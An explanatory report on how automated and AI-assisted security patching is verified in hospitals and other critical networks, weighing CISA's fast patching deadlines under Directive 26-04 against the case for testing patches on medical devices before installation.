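# Verification requirements for automated patching in hospitals and other critical networks

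## What automated patching is, and why hospitals are a hard case

Automated patching is the use of software to write, check or install patches, with or without a person's approval at each step. A patch is a change to a program that removes a security flaw, meaning one an attacker could use. Phones and office computers have installed patches on their own for years. AI systems that can find flaws and write the fixes are newer, and attackers now have similar tools. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know of or use before any patch exists. Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first.

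A patch is also a change to a working system, and can break it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains that installing patches quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption. Testing first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, takes up staff, and can still miss the problem. Both dangers were visible in one week of November 2026. US hospitals were installing Oracle's fixes for the Java flaw known as Java4Shell, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). That same week, experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) named hurried patching as a likely cause of outages at banks, airlines and workplaces.

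### From a flaw to a repaired machine

Many hospital imaging systems include DCMTK, an open-source toolkit for medical images. In 2026 an AI-assisted review of its code found five flaws. One of them let someone who hadn't logged in read scheduling records, which show who is having a scan and when. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes what happened next.

Outside researchers or the vendor's own engineers normally find the flaws. Here that took less than a week, on code that was new to the reviewers. The maintainers, the programmers who look after the project, wrote the fixes and began publishing them within a day of the report. Testing comes next, and much of it has long been automatic. A suite of tests runs the program and checks for regressions, which are faults the change has introduced into something that worked before.

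Then the vendor releases a numbered version and signs it. A signature is a cryptographic code that only the holder of the vendor's private key can produce, so the receiving machine can check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Signing is automated, but people usually make the decision to release. The DCMTK corrections stalled at this step. They were public from 12 May, but the official warning came seven weeks later, and no numbered version accompanied it. Hospitals had only a snapshot of source code, and a hospital cannot usually rebuild the software of a scanner it has bought. It has to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to add the fix, retest the product and issue an update. Meanwhile, anyone reading the public code could have worked out what the corrections were for, though the official warning reports no attacks.

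Agarwal concludes that AI shortened the steps up to the fix but none of the steps after it. This conclusion rests on two cases, but it fits an estimate that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. That estimate is behind ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, a US government research programme on hospital patching.

If a release had arrived, the operator, here the hospital, would have made the next decision. Staff rank the patch against others and schedule its installation. To rank it, they may use the KEV catalogue, a list of flaws known to have been exploited, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Software can do part of the ranking and scheduling by applying rules that people agreed on beforehand. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend such planning because no organisation has the staff to assess every new flaw from scratch. A gate is a point at which the patch stops until a person or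 test supplies the required evidence or approval.

Installation can be fully automatic, including the restart that many patches need to take effect. The health check afterwards can be automatic too, confirming that the patch is in place and monitoring for odd behaviour. In a staged rollout, the operator patches a few machines, waits, and patches the rest only if those stay healthy. If they do not, rollback returns them to their earlier state by removing the patch or restoring a backup.

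### Three practices with one name

The most familiar form of automated patching is installing a vendor's patch automatically. The vendor has written and tested the change, so the hospital needs to know that the file is genuine and will work with everything else on site. Andrew Carney, who manages UPGRADE, told Hurley in *A pro explains how to UPGRADE patch management in healthcare* that even a vendor-approved patch may come with no evidence that it won't disrupt a particular hospital's mix of devices.

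A machine can also write a fix and offer it to the software's maintainers. CodeMender, an AI agent that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced, changes the code, tests the result for regressions and sends the patches that pass to a human reviewer. Open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes during the research phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. The most important check here is whether the code change removes the cause of the flaw or only one symptom. Human review helps, but it is not fully reliable. Earlier research reviewed in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found that developers were more inclined to adopt patches from specialised security tools than from general repair tools, even when the patches were wrong. A bad fix that gets past the reviewer must still pass the vendor's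 release testing before it reaches a hospital.

That backstop disappears when a machine writes a change and applies it to a running system without the vendor. Parts of the technique already exist. Binary Ninja (2025), whose product analyses compiled programs, describes how an outside team used automated tools to find flaws that would have let an attacker take control of the Contec CMS8000, a bedside patient monitor. The team wrote its own patch and shared it with the manufacturer and regulators. UPGRADE aims to go further, with a platform that detects flaws, develops defences and helps to install them across a hospital, although Carney told Hurley that people will still make the decisions. Whoever installs a change without the vendor takes on all the checking the vendor would have done on the code, the device and the network around it. Souppaya and Scarfone also warn that customers who update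 safety-critical equipment on their own may void the warranty and lose the manufacturer's support.

### What "verified" can mean

Calling a patch "verified" can mean that the patch is authentic (it comes unaltered from the stated source), effective (it closes the flaw) or harmless (it breaks nothing else).

Authenticity is the easiest property to verify, because a machine can check a patch's signature in moments and the result is the same in every hospital. But a valid signature is not evidence of the patch's quality. A contributor to 24x7 Magazine, a trade publication for hospital equipment staff, recalls a hospital that installed an authentic vendor patch on its infusion pumps without testing it. Within a day, dozens of pumps were showing problems. The hospital is unnamed, so the account only illustrates the risk and doesn't show how often such problems occur.

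One way to test whether a patch works is to repeat the attack. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) required an attack to work on the original program, fail once the patch was applied, and work again once the patch was removed. The last step helps rule out that the attack failed for some unrelated reason. All 23 machine-written patches passed, but only 11 were for an independent outside codebase, and the researchers call the system a prototype, not a general test of correctness.

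A patch can also stop one attack without fixing the flaw, which another attack may then reach by a different route. *SoK* (2026), a study of a US government contest for systems that find and fix flaws, describes patches that guarded one place where a program called faulty code but left the faulty code unchanged. A patch that passes the available tests is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. Mathematical methods may narrow the gap between plausible and correct patches. Binary Ninja reports that a tool called CodeHawk mathematically confirmed that Contec's own update fixed the monitor's flaw. The company has a commercial interest in the tool, and its claim covers only effectiveness, so a monitor could pass such a check and still show the wrong heart rate.

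Harmlessness is the hardest to establish because "nothing else" covers so much. Some of the patches in *SoK* stopped a crash but also changed the program's behavior in ways its functional tests did not cover. Whether a patch is harmless also varies from site to site. Engineers can first try a change on a digital twin, a software replica of equipment or a network. Galois, a company working on UPGRADE, describes a model of a hospital network that lets software check, before a change is installed, whether it preserves every critical function. The check is reliable only to the extent that the model matches the real hospital.

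### Inside a hospital network

Office computers and ward workstations are mostly ordinary PCs, and patching them is much like patching PCs anywhere. But Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift because any delay may affect care. Nearly every department also depends on the servers that hold patient records and medical images.

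The same network connects the medical devices, including infusion pumps (which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate), bedside monitors, ultrasound machines, and CT and MRI scanners. It may also connect the building's ventilation, fire systems and door locks. These building controls are operational technology (OT), which means computers that control physical equipment.

*Patching Up* (Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, 2025), reprinted in full in *Security by Expectation* (Kustosch, 2026), gives the best account of how hospitals patch medical devices. It draws on interviews with 20 hospital staff at nine organisations in the Netherlands, Italy and the UK, and with three manufacturers. Staff estimated that each organisation had between 5,000 and 100,000 pieces of medical equipment, of which between a few hundred and nearly 5,000 were on the network. One hospital dealt with about 400 suppliers.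 Portable devices get moved around, and some technicians wished they could attach tracking tags to find them for the next update. The hospitals that agreed to take part may well be better organised than most, so patching at hospitals in general could be worse.

Responsibility is also divided. IT departments usually run the network, while biomedical engineers look after the devices. IT staff like frequent updates, but one biomedical engineer told Kustosch that engineers tend to think, "Hey, this is working fine. Let's keep it that way."

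### Why the devices are hard to patch

Many devices run almost around the clock, so even a 15-minute restart means negotiating with staff in a ward or operating theatre. Every device update that interviewees described to Kustosch needed someone at the machine, often with a USB stick or a laptop. One organisation took six months to update 200 heart-tracing (ECG) machines. Remote updating is often available, but hospitals rarely choose it because updates can disrupt care. In one case, a laptop that was part of a medical device began updating its operating system during an operation. Elsewhere, a staff member accepted an on-screen prompt, the update ran for several hours, and the hospital cancelled half a day of appointments.

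A hospital also cannot simply change a device's software itself. According to a fact sheet from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, the manufacturer must validate every software change, which means showing that the device still does its job safely. The FDA does not typically need to review changes that only strengthen security, so hospitals mostly wait for the manufacturer. ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020), guidance from an organisation that evaluates medical equipment, advises hospitals not to patch any device, even the laptop attached to an ultrasound probe, without specific instructions from the device's manufacturer.

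Finding out which devices need a patch is also difficult. A vulnerability scanner sends probes across the network and analyses the replies, but an old device not designed for such traffic may freeze or restart, which is hazardous at a patient's bedside. Passively monitoring network traffic is safer but reveals less about what software each device runs. None of the nine organisations in Kustosch tracked the versions, available updates and known flaws of all its connected devices.

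Old software stays in service because the equipment around it still works. Biomedical engineers consider 10 to 15 years a normal life for a device, which can be longer than the maker of its operating system issues patches. Moving to a newer system costs money, and two interviewees put a single update to a single device at around 10,000 euros. US security requirements for new devices offer limited help with devices already in use. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, they do not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023 unless a later change needs a new review. Many hospitals are also short of funds. In a talk reported by Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026, researchers described rural US hospitals as struggling to stay open.

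Power and water systems also rely on long-lived equipment that has to keep running, and on suppliers who must test a change before the operator can use it. Agarwal's other case concerned libIEC61850, software that carries control and protection messages inside electrical substations. Fixes began to appear in public on 8 May 2026, and the release and the official warning came 76 days later. Formal testing could begin only then, and a maintenance window and perhaps a site visit still had to follow. Hospitals have a more varied mix of devices, many of them portable and some attached to patients. Carney told Hurley that health care takes an extremely long time to patch compared with other critical sectors.

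People who accept these facts still disagree about how much checking should come before a machine installs a patch. Some would patch at once because attackers will not wait for testing. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said hospitals must "patch before they hack", Inquisitr reported. Others would test every patch before installation and, on a medical device, wait for the manufacturer's approval. A third group would first block the attack with a mitigation, such as a filter or the isolation of the vulnerable machine, and fix the flaw later, when a patch is ready and the machine is not in use. A fourth group would let machines act alone only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as on an office laptop, and would require human approval wherever a patient could come to harm.

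## The case for patching at once

One reason to patch immediately is that a vendor's fix reveals the flaw it repairs. Few people may know about the flaw before the fix is published, but afterwards anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see from the changed lines where the weakness was. A hospital that tests the patch for two weeks is running software with a publicly exposed weakness during that time.

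Working attack code can appear soon after a patch. Ivanti Sentry is a gateway that controls traffic between employees' phones and an organisation's internal systems. A serious flaw in it entered the US vulnerability database on 9 June 2026, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-10520 Detail* (2026). The next day, researchers at the security company watchTowr published an analysis that included working attack code, Rapid7 (2026) reported. According to SC Media, the researchers noted that the patch stopped Sentry from running text supplied by visitors and blocked all requests from people who had not logged in. Those changes come close to revealing how to attack an unpatched system, which will run a command sent by someone who has not logged in.

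By 11 June there were reports that attackers had started using the flaw right after the code came out, according to Cal-CSIC's *CSIC Cyber Advisory Critical Vulnerabilities Impacting Ivanti Sentry* (2026), a warning from California's state cybersecurity centre. Ivanti said the activity had appeared only on honeypots, decoy machines that researchers put online to attract attackers, SecurityWeek reported. A scan cited by SC Media found 19 vulnerable Sentry machines on the public internet, two of them with backdoors. Even if Ivanti is right, someone was trying the attack within about two days. The case is weaker evidence that attackers study patches themselves, because watchTowr studied this one and published the result.

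AI could speed up both reading the change and writing the attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives this as a reason for the new patching rules in *BOD 26-04* (2026), though it says only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and the first attacks. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters more bluntly that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" over systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk (quoted in KSL's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*).

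Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to uncover decades of hidden flaws, causing a "patch wave", a flood of critical updates for every kind of software at once. eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to start with anything that faces the internet and work inwards, turn on automatic updates wherever possible, and replace old systems that can no longer receive patches. As an example of the speed involved, the article reports that researchers at the security company Theori searched Linux's cryptographic code with an AI tool for about an hour and found a flaw that gives an attacker full control of every major version of Linux shipped since 2017. The details became public before all the Linux distributors had issued the fix.

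### Why supporters accept some outages

The Council on Foreign Relations published James Lindsay's *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* on 3 December 2026, after the run of outages that officials blamed on patching. Lindsay argues for accepting some breakage, calling a flight delayed by a few hours or a bank account that a customer briefly cannot check "a small price to pay" for preventing far more damaging attacks.

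One argument for patching at once is that an operator can usually roll back a bad patch but cannot recall patient records that a thief has copied. Patching late does not undo a break-in either, because an intruder who got in through the flaw may have set up another way in. "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA said in a statement quoted in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*.

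John Riggi of the American Hospital Association expressed the same urgency in November 2026, when he advised hospitals installing Oracle's fixes for a Java flaw to "patch before they hack". But Lindsay's examples are flights and banking. If a patch breaks an infusion pump, the hospital can restore the software, but that does not undo harm to a patient who missed a dose in the meantime. Lindsay also doesn't estimate how much damage fast patching prevents, and mentions that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks have fallen in recent months.

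Even an operator who patches at once has time to check a patch's signature, but has little time to test whether the patch is harmless on that particular network. Faults that testing might have caught then show up after installation, and the operator has to notice them and roll the patch back.

### What Directive 26-04 requires

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It applies to the civilian agencies of the US executive branch, but not to national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It also covers systems that contractors or cloud companies run for an agency, and the agency must ensure that they comply, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The directive does not bind private hospitals, power companies or water utilities. CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure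 to adopt the same measures, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

The directive replaces two older ones, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 (CISA, 2026). BOD 19-02 dealt with flaws in systems reachable from the internet. BOD 22-01 set up the KEV catalogue in 2021 and gave every flaw in it a fixed deadline, 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software. Agencies also no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS, a standard severity score, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

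The deadline now depends on four variables, each with two possible values:

- **KEV status:** whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue.
- **Exposure:** whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- **Automation:** whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to breaking in.
- **Technical impact:** whether the attack gives total control of the software (or reveals everything on the system), or only partial control.

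CISA publishes the answers for KEV status, automation and impact. Each agency has to work out exposure for itself, machine by machine.

These variables produce 16 combinations. CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how to apply the directive in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. The deadlines below come from that guide's decision table. "Check" means forensic triage, in which the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

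| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In KEV, exposed** | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |
| **In KEV, not exposed** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

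Some published summaries get parts of this wrong or leave them out. Any three of the four conditions are enough for a three-day deadline, but CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gives the example of a flaw that meets all four, which could suggest that all four are needed. In the CERT/CC table, a KEV flaw that gives total control gets 14 days and no check if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. Tenable puts every KEV flaw that gives total control in the top tier, whatever the other two answers. A flaw that gives total control and meets no other condition can also wait for the upgrade, though Tenable describes that tier as for flaws that meet none of the conditions.

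The forensic check affects the order of work as well as the amount. Many patches need a restart, which erases any traces of an intruder that exist only in the computer's memory. In its guidance, CISA therefore tells agencies to collect the evidence before they install the patch, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

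According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, agencies had to start revising their patching policies at once and update their processes by 7 August 2026. They must meet the deadlines in the table from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP also reminds cloud providers that these deadlines are maximums and that providers should move much faster.

### One flaw through the table

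Patching deadlines can change quickly, as the one for the Ivanti Sentry flaw did. An attacker could use the flaw to run commands as root, which gave them full control of the machine. CISA also rated the attack as automatable, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-10520* (2026).

When the flaw became public on 9 June, it was not yet in the KEV catalogue. An agency with a Sentry machine open to the internet would have had three days to patch it, with no forensic check required. If outsiders could not reach the machine, the agency would have had 60 days.

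CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 11 June, a Thursday, with a due date of 14 June. The directive counts calendar days, so the weekend gave agencies no extra time. The exposed machine now met all four conditions and needed a forensic check as well. The machine that outsiders could not reach now met three, so its allowance fell from 60 days to three, also with a check. (CISA set this due date straight away, although the directive gave agencies until December to meet the new deadlines in every case.)

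The table gives the second machine the most urgent deadline, even though it cannot be reached from outside. According to CISA's catalogue entry, reprinted in Tech for Dev's *Ivanti Sentry OS Command Injection Vulnerability* (2026), the attack works where a Sentry machine is unmanaged and reachable from outside. The deadline may be sensible if an intruder already inside the network could reach the machine, but an agency cannot use the table's four variables to show that this is impossible.

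According to Inside Privacy, taking a machine off the internet can extend its patching deadline, but by how much depends on the answers to the directive's other three questions. For Sentry, it would have extended the deadline from three days to 60 before the KEV listing and made no difference afterwards. For a KEV flaw that gives attackers total control but that they cannot automate, it extends the deadline from three days to 14 and removes the forensic check. So under the directive, operators who block an attack first can sometimes take longer to patch.

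### How much of the work is urgent

CISA's directive requires agencies to patch only some flaws within three days, though headlines suggested the deadline applied to all of them. Before issuing the directive, CISA tried the new deadlines on the flaws at one large civilian agency. About 1% fell into the three-day tier and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. The rest, a little under 40%, would have had deadlines of 14 or 60 days.

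The directive therefore speeds up work on a small group of flaws and lets agencies postpone most of the others. Butera told reporters that the longer deadlines should free up time for the urgent patches. In May, officials had discussed cutting the time for flaws in the KEV catalogue to as little as three days, according to ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*. The final rule is narrower, and a KEV flaw that meets no other condition still gets 14 days.

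The trial covered only one agency, which CISA did not name in the press accounts, and another agency might have many more machines facing the internet. Tenable describes the percentages as shares of vulnerability instances, so one flaw on 500 computers would count 500 times. At an agency with 200,000 instances, 1% would still mean 2,000 urgent repairs. CyberScoop reported that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

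The first week gave Beardsley some support. CISA added five flaws to the catalogue between 11 and 16 June and set a three-day deadline for four of them, according to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for IT service companies. The fifth, in Cisco network management software, got two weeks because an attacker had to log in first. These numbers are consistent with the trial because most flaws never enter the catalogue, but those that do often meet two of the other conditions as well.

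A hospital that used the same table might get a different mix again. Many of its medical devices are not directly reachable from the internet, which would tend to lengthen their deadlines. But the table does not account for what the machine does. The same flaw would get the same deadline in a ventilator and an office printer if the four answers matched, even though a failed patch could do far more harm on the ventilator.

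### The objection that three days is too short to test

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". IANS Research finds them shorter than those of most large organisations with well-developed security programmes. Most organisations are far from meeting them. Two CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cited Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, and that the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

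For the most dangerous flaws, the time available for testing is shorter than three days. CISA's recommended timetable, as Inside Privacy summarises it, starts when a flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Within two hours, staff should decide whether the flaw needs a forensic check. Between two and 24 hours, they should save the evidence and then install the patch. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third. That summary includes no step for testing the patch. An agency could still try the patch on a few machines during the first day, but a fault that takes a week to appear would reach every machine before anyone saw it.

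CISA replies that it considered feasibility. "That is why we didn't choose, for example, a 24-hour deadline," Butera said, according to AFCEA, adding that agencies would be able to meet the three-day deadline. CISA had discussed the timing with a few agencies beforehand and has offered to help with the forensic work. Beardsley remains "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet the deadline. Butera's answer also addresses only whether agencies can install patches in time, while the objection about testing is that patches installed in time may break something.

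CISA's FAQ treats installing the patch as the default even in hard cases, according to the Wiley Rein article. An agency should contact CISA if a "special use case" would make a particular patch severely difficult to install. FedRAMP gives cloud providers more freedom, letting them miss a KEV deadline for valid technical reasons or mitigate a flaw enough that it no longer needs a full repair.

Wiley Rein also points out that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. Under the catalogue entry for Sentry, agencies must stop using the product if no mitigation is available. A hospital may manage without a phone gateway for a few days, but it would struggle without its only CT scanner.

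Hospitals may come under pressure to follow the timetable anyway. IANS Research expects cyber insurers to include parts of the directive in their policies, and Wiley Rein warns that people may mistake it for a schedule that every organisation should follow. CISA's offer to discuss hard cases is for federal agencies, so a private hospital that adopted the deadlines would have to write its own exceptions, beginning with medical devices whose manufacturers have not yet approved the patch.

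## The case for testing every patch before it is installed

Many plant engineers, device makers and clinical safety staff would make testing the rule and require an exception to install an untested patch. They consider an untested patch a hazard in itself. Staff know how a ventilator behaves because they use it every day. After a software change, whatever its purpose, they know less about how it will behave, and a patient's condition may be the first sign of a fault.

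The fullest statement of this reasoning is in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). On an office network, the main concern is keeping data secret and accurate. For OT, NIST puts human safety first and the physical process second, and warns that even a momentary stoppage may be unacceptable. "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable," it adds. Engineers often shorten this to "availability before confidentiality". Staff may miss a cardiac arrest if a bedside monitor goes blank, which is a more serious harm than the loss of privacy if it leaks a patient's heart rate. But putting availability first doesn't settle the argument, because ransomware also shuts machines down.

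NIST counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have, but it warns that a patch may remove a flaw and still "introduce a greater risk from a production or safety perspective". For example, a patch to the operating system may stop part of a control program from working. NIST wants both the vendor and the operator to test each update thoroughly. It also wants people who know the equipment to schedule the installation for a planned outage, and suggests keeping automated patching for OT separate from automated patching for everything else. The guide is mainly about industrial plants, but most of its reasoning carries over to medical devices. Hospitals do have more room to replace equipment, since they can often swap one infusion pump for another, which a power station can't do with its turbine.

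Some device makers give similar advice. Spacelabs Healthcare, which makes patient monitors, tells customers to apply patches when they are available and "after they have been validated". After the November 2026 outages, former US security officials made the milder point that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if staff are not careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

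Supporters of testing also worry that a bad update sent to every machine will make them all fail at once. In July 2024, for example, a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers and interrupted critical hospital care, according to GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024). Backup machines are little help if they received the same update at the same time, because they will probably fail too.

### The heart monitor that went black

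On 8 February 2016, a screen went black during a heart catheterisation at a US hospital. In this procedure, doctors pass a thin tube, called a catheter, through a blood vessel to examine the heart. The hospital's doctors were using a system called Merge Hemo, which has two parts, according to Softpedia's *Medical equipment crashes during heart procedure because of antivirus scan*. One is a device that collects readings through the catheter. The other is a program on an ordinary computer, linked to the device by cable, that displays and records them.

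The computer also had antivirus software set to scan every hour. A scan began during the procedure and blocked the program's access to the live readings, so the program crashed. The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the system. They then completed the procedure successfully.

The FDA's record of the crash blames the hospital. As quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*, it attributes the crash to "the customer not following instructions" on installing antivirus software, which were to scan only the files most at risk and to skip medical images and patient data. IBTimes UK presents this as the finding of an FDA investigation, but Softpedia explains that the manufacturer, Merge Healthcare, investigated the crash of its own product and filed the report with the FDA. The wording fits Softpedia's account,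 since the report refers to "our experience" of badly configured antivirus software.

A test could have caught the problem before a patient was involved. The simplest check, comparing the antivirus settings with Merge's instructions, would have revealed the conflict without any equipment. A trial on a spare computer might also have found it, but only if the trial lasted more than an hour, so that a scan would start, and the program was receiving simulated readings during the scan. A technician who just installed the antivirus software and opened the program would have seen a normal screen.

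This incident shows how a routine security measure that would cause no trouble on an office computer can stop a medical program while staff are relying on it. The cause was a badly chosen setting, not a faulty patch, so the incident is not evidence of how often patches fail.

Two months later, Merge began recalling two other products, which store images of patients' eyes. An antivirus scan could wrongly identify a new image as an unwanted file and delete it permanently, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017). The recall covered every version, and 1,627 sites were potentially affected. A single test before installation might well miss this fault, because antivirus companies keep changing the signatures their software uses to recognise malicious files, and a new signature could match images that earlier ones did not. NIST advises operators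 to test new signatures as well as new versions of the software.

### What a proper test involves

Suppose a hospital needs to install a Windows patch on the computers in a ward's central monitoring station, where nurses watch readings from many bedside monitors at once.

Staff begin by listing the computers that run the station, the versions of Windows and the monitoring program on each one, and whatever else is installed. This alone can be a large job, given how incomplete Kustosch found hospitals' records to be.

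Next they need a compatibility statement, in which the manufacturer of the monitoring system confirms that the patch works with that version of its product. Microsoft will have tested the patch already, but it cannot test it with every medical program that runs on Windows. *How to fix a bug in a fix*, an account by Google's security research team Project Zero, reports that some updates also need another company's review before release, as when mobile networks approve updates for phones (Silvanovich, 2026). A device manufacturer's approval serves a similar purpose, although it usually comes after the patch is public.

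The third step is a bench test. Technicians install the patch on an identical computer away from patients, connect a bedside monitor and feed it a simulated heartbeat. If the hospital has no separate test machine, it may be able to use a backup. For antivirus updates, NIST suggests updating a backup operator screen first and confirming that the screen has not slowed down before updating the main one. As the Merge case suggests, the test should run long enough to include scheduled scans, backups and restarts.

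Technicians then check the alarms and data links. They simulate a dangerous heart rhythm and confirm that the alarm sounds at the station and that the reading reaches the patient's record. They should also unplug the network cable to see whether anyone gets a warning. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes a heart intensive care unit where the central monitoring system lost its server connection twice on 18 January 2026, at about 11 am and 1 pm. The system gave no alert, and staff discovered the problem only at 4 pm, when they looked for recordings that did not exist. The investigation did not attribute the failure to a patch and found no confirmed harm to patients. But if a patch broke the same connection, staff could take just as long to notice.

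In a clinical hazard review, nurses, doctors and engineers consider what the technical results mean for patients. A two-second screen delay that may not matter in an office could matter in intensive care. The reviewers go through each function that might fail, ask how staff would notice and respond, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The last two steps are scheduling downtime and preparing a rollback. According to NIST, OT operators must often plan outages days or weeks ahead. The rollback plan needs a recent backup, and staff should practise restoring it beforehand. In Jabin's case, a trained staff member followed the instructions for restarting the system, but the command did nothing and the screen then froze. The IT department had to restart the main computer.

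The most useful figures on how long all this takes come from Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*. They studied an Australian state's health agency and the American company it paid to patch the operating systems on its 1,500 servers. The agency's standard timetable was as follows:

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Obtain the patch | 2 days from release |
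| Scan, assess and prioritise | By the end of week 1 |
| Test | By the end of week 2 |
| Install | By the end of week 4 |
| Resolve any problems afterwards | By the next monthly cycle |

The agency's four-week timetable is far longer than the three days CISA allows for the most dangerous flaws, but it did not apply to every patch. The agency aimed to install high-risk critical patches within 48 hours, which leaves no room for a week of testing. It was willing to shorten its formal testing stage when an attack seemed likely enough.

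### When waiting turns into never

People who want to patch at once object that "wait for testing" often becomes "never". Dissanayake and colleagues provide the best evidence. They analysed records of patching meetings from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of them. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 were late and 57 were on time; they left out the rest for reasons such as missing dates. About 70% of the tasks they could judge were therefore late. The share of all patches that were late is probably lower, because a list of 268 tasks over more than four years, for 1,500 servers, is likely to consist mostly of problems.

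Testing accounted for only 15% of the delayed tasks, but those tasks ran 3.6 months late on average, the longest delay of any stage along with assessment. One testing task that should have taken a week took a year because many of the new patches would not install until the servers had older bundles of updates.

Most delays happened elsewhere, with installation accounting for 54% of the late tasks, often because hospitals were reluctant to allow downtime or because a patch needed several restarts and would not fit into the usual four-hour slot. The researchers counted 417 instances of nine causes of delay. The most common was poor coordination (25%), followed by late information or other input (17%). In one case, the patching team asked to move a server's slot from midnight to 6 am to avoid a clash with a backup, and the department concerned had still not replied five weeks later.

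These results weaken the objection. A hospital that stopped testing would still have to negotiate downtime, wait for replies and find staff. It would also have more failures, which cause delays of their own. When the Australian teams installed a faulty patch, they could spend a long time looking for the error before they realised that the patch had caused it. The study covers servers in one state, however, and testing might account for more of the delay with medical devices, where hospitals also have to wait for the manufacturer. *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue*, a case report on a security patch that disrupted hospital software, points out that research on the subject is sparse.

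A patch can take a long time to reach patients even after the manufacturer has approved it. In 2016, researchers found a flaw in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, including pacemakers, that put an estimated 465,000 patients at risk. The company issued a series of software updates so that patients would not need surgery to replace the device. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, and none of them had a pacing failure. Supporters of testing can cite the lack of pacing failures, while critics can point out that most patients left the clinic without the update.

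### Too few spare devices and too many patches

Another objection is that many hospitals have nothing to test on. A hospital with 200 infusion pumps can take one out of use for a day to test a patch, but a hospital cannot do that with its only CT scanner. Servers can have the same problem. One of the contractor's staff told Dissanayake and colleagues that some systems had no test environment, so staff tested applications on the live system, "which can cause many failures leading to delays". In those cases, patients' care depends on the machine being tested, even though the hospital has a testing policy.

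Tests also cannot cover every configuration. A hospital with five models of monitor, four versions of the software and three antivirus settings has 60 possible combinations, not counting differences in the networks and servers the monitors connect to. Digital twins may let technicians try more of these combinations, but technicians will still have to choose which ones to test and may miss the one that fails.

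The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026, more than it had ever fixed in a whole year, and another 1,093 in November, according to *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026). Some officials have already lowered their standards in response. Colin Hankey, a chief information officer at the US State Department, said the pace of patching "requires us to accept a little more risk" than before (Breaking Defense, 2026).

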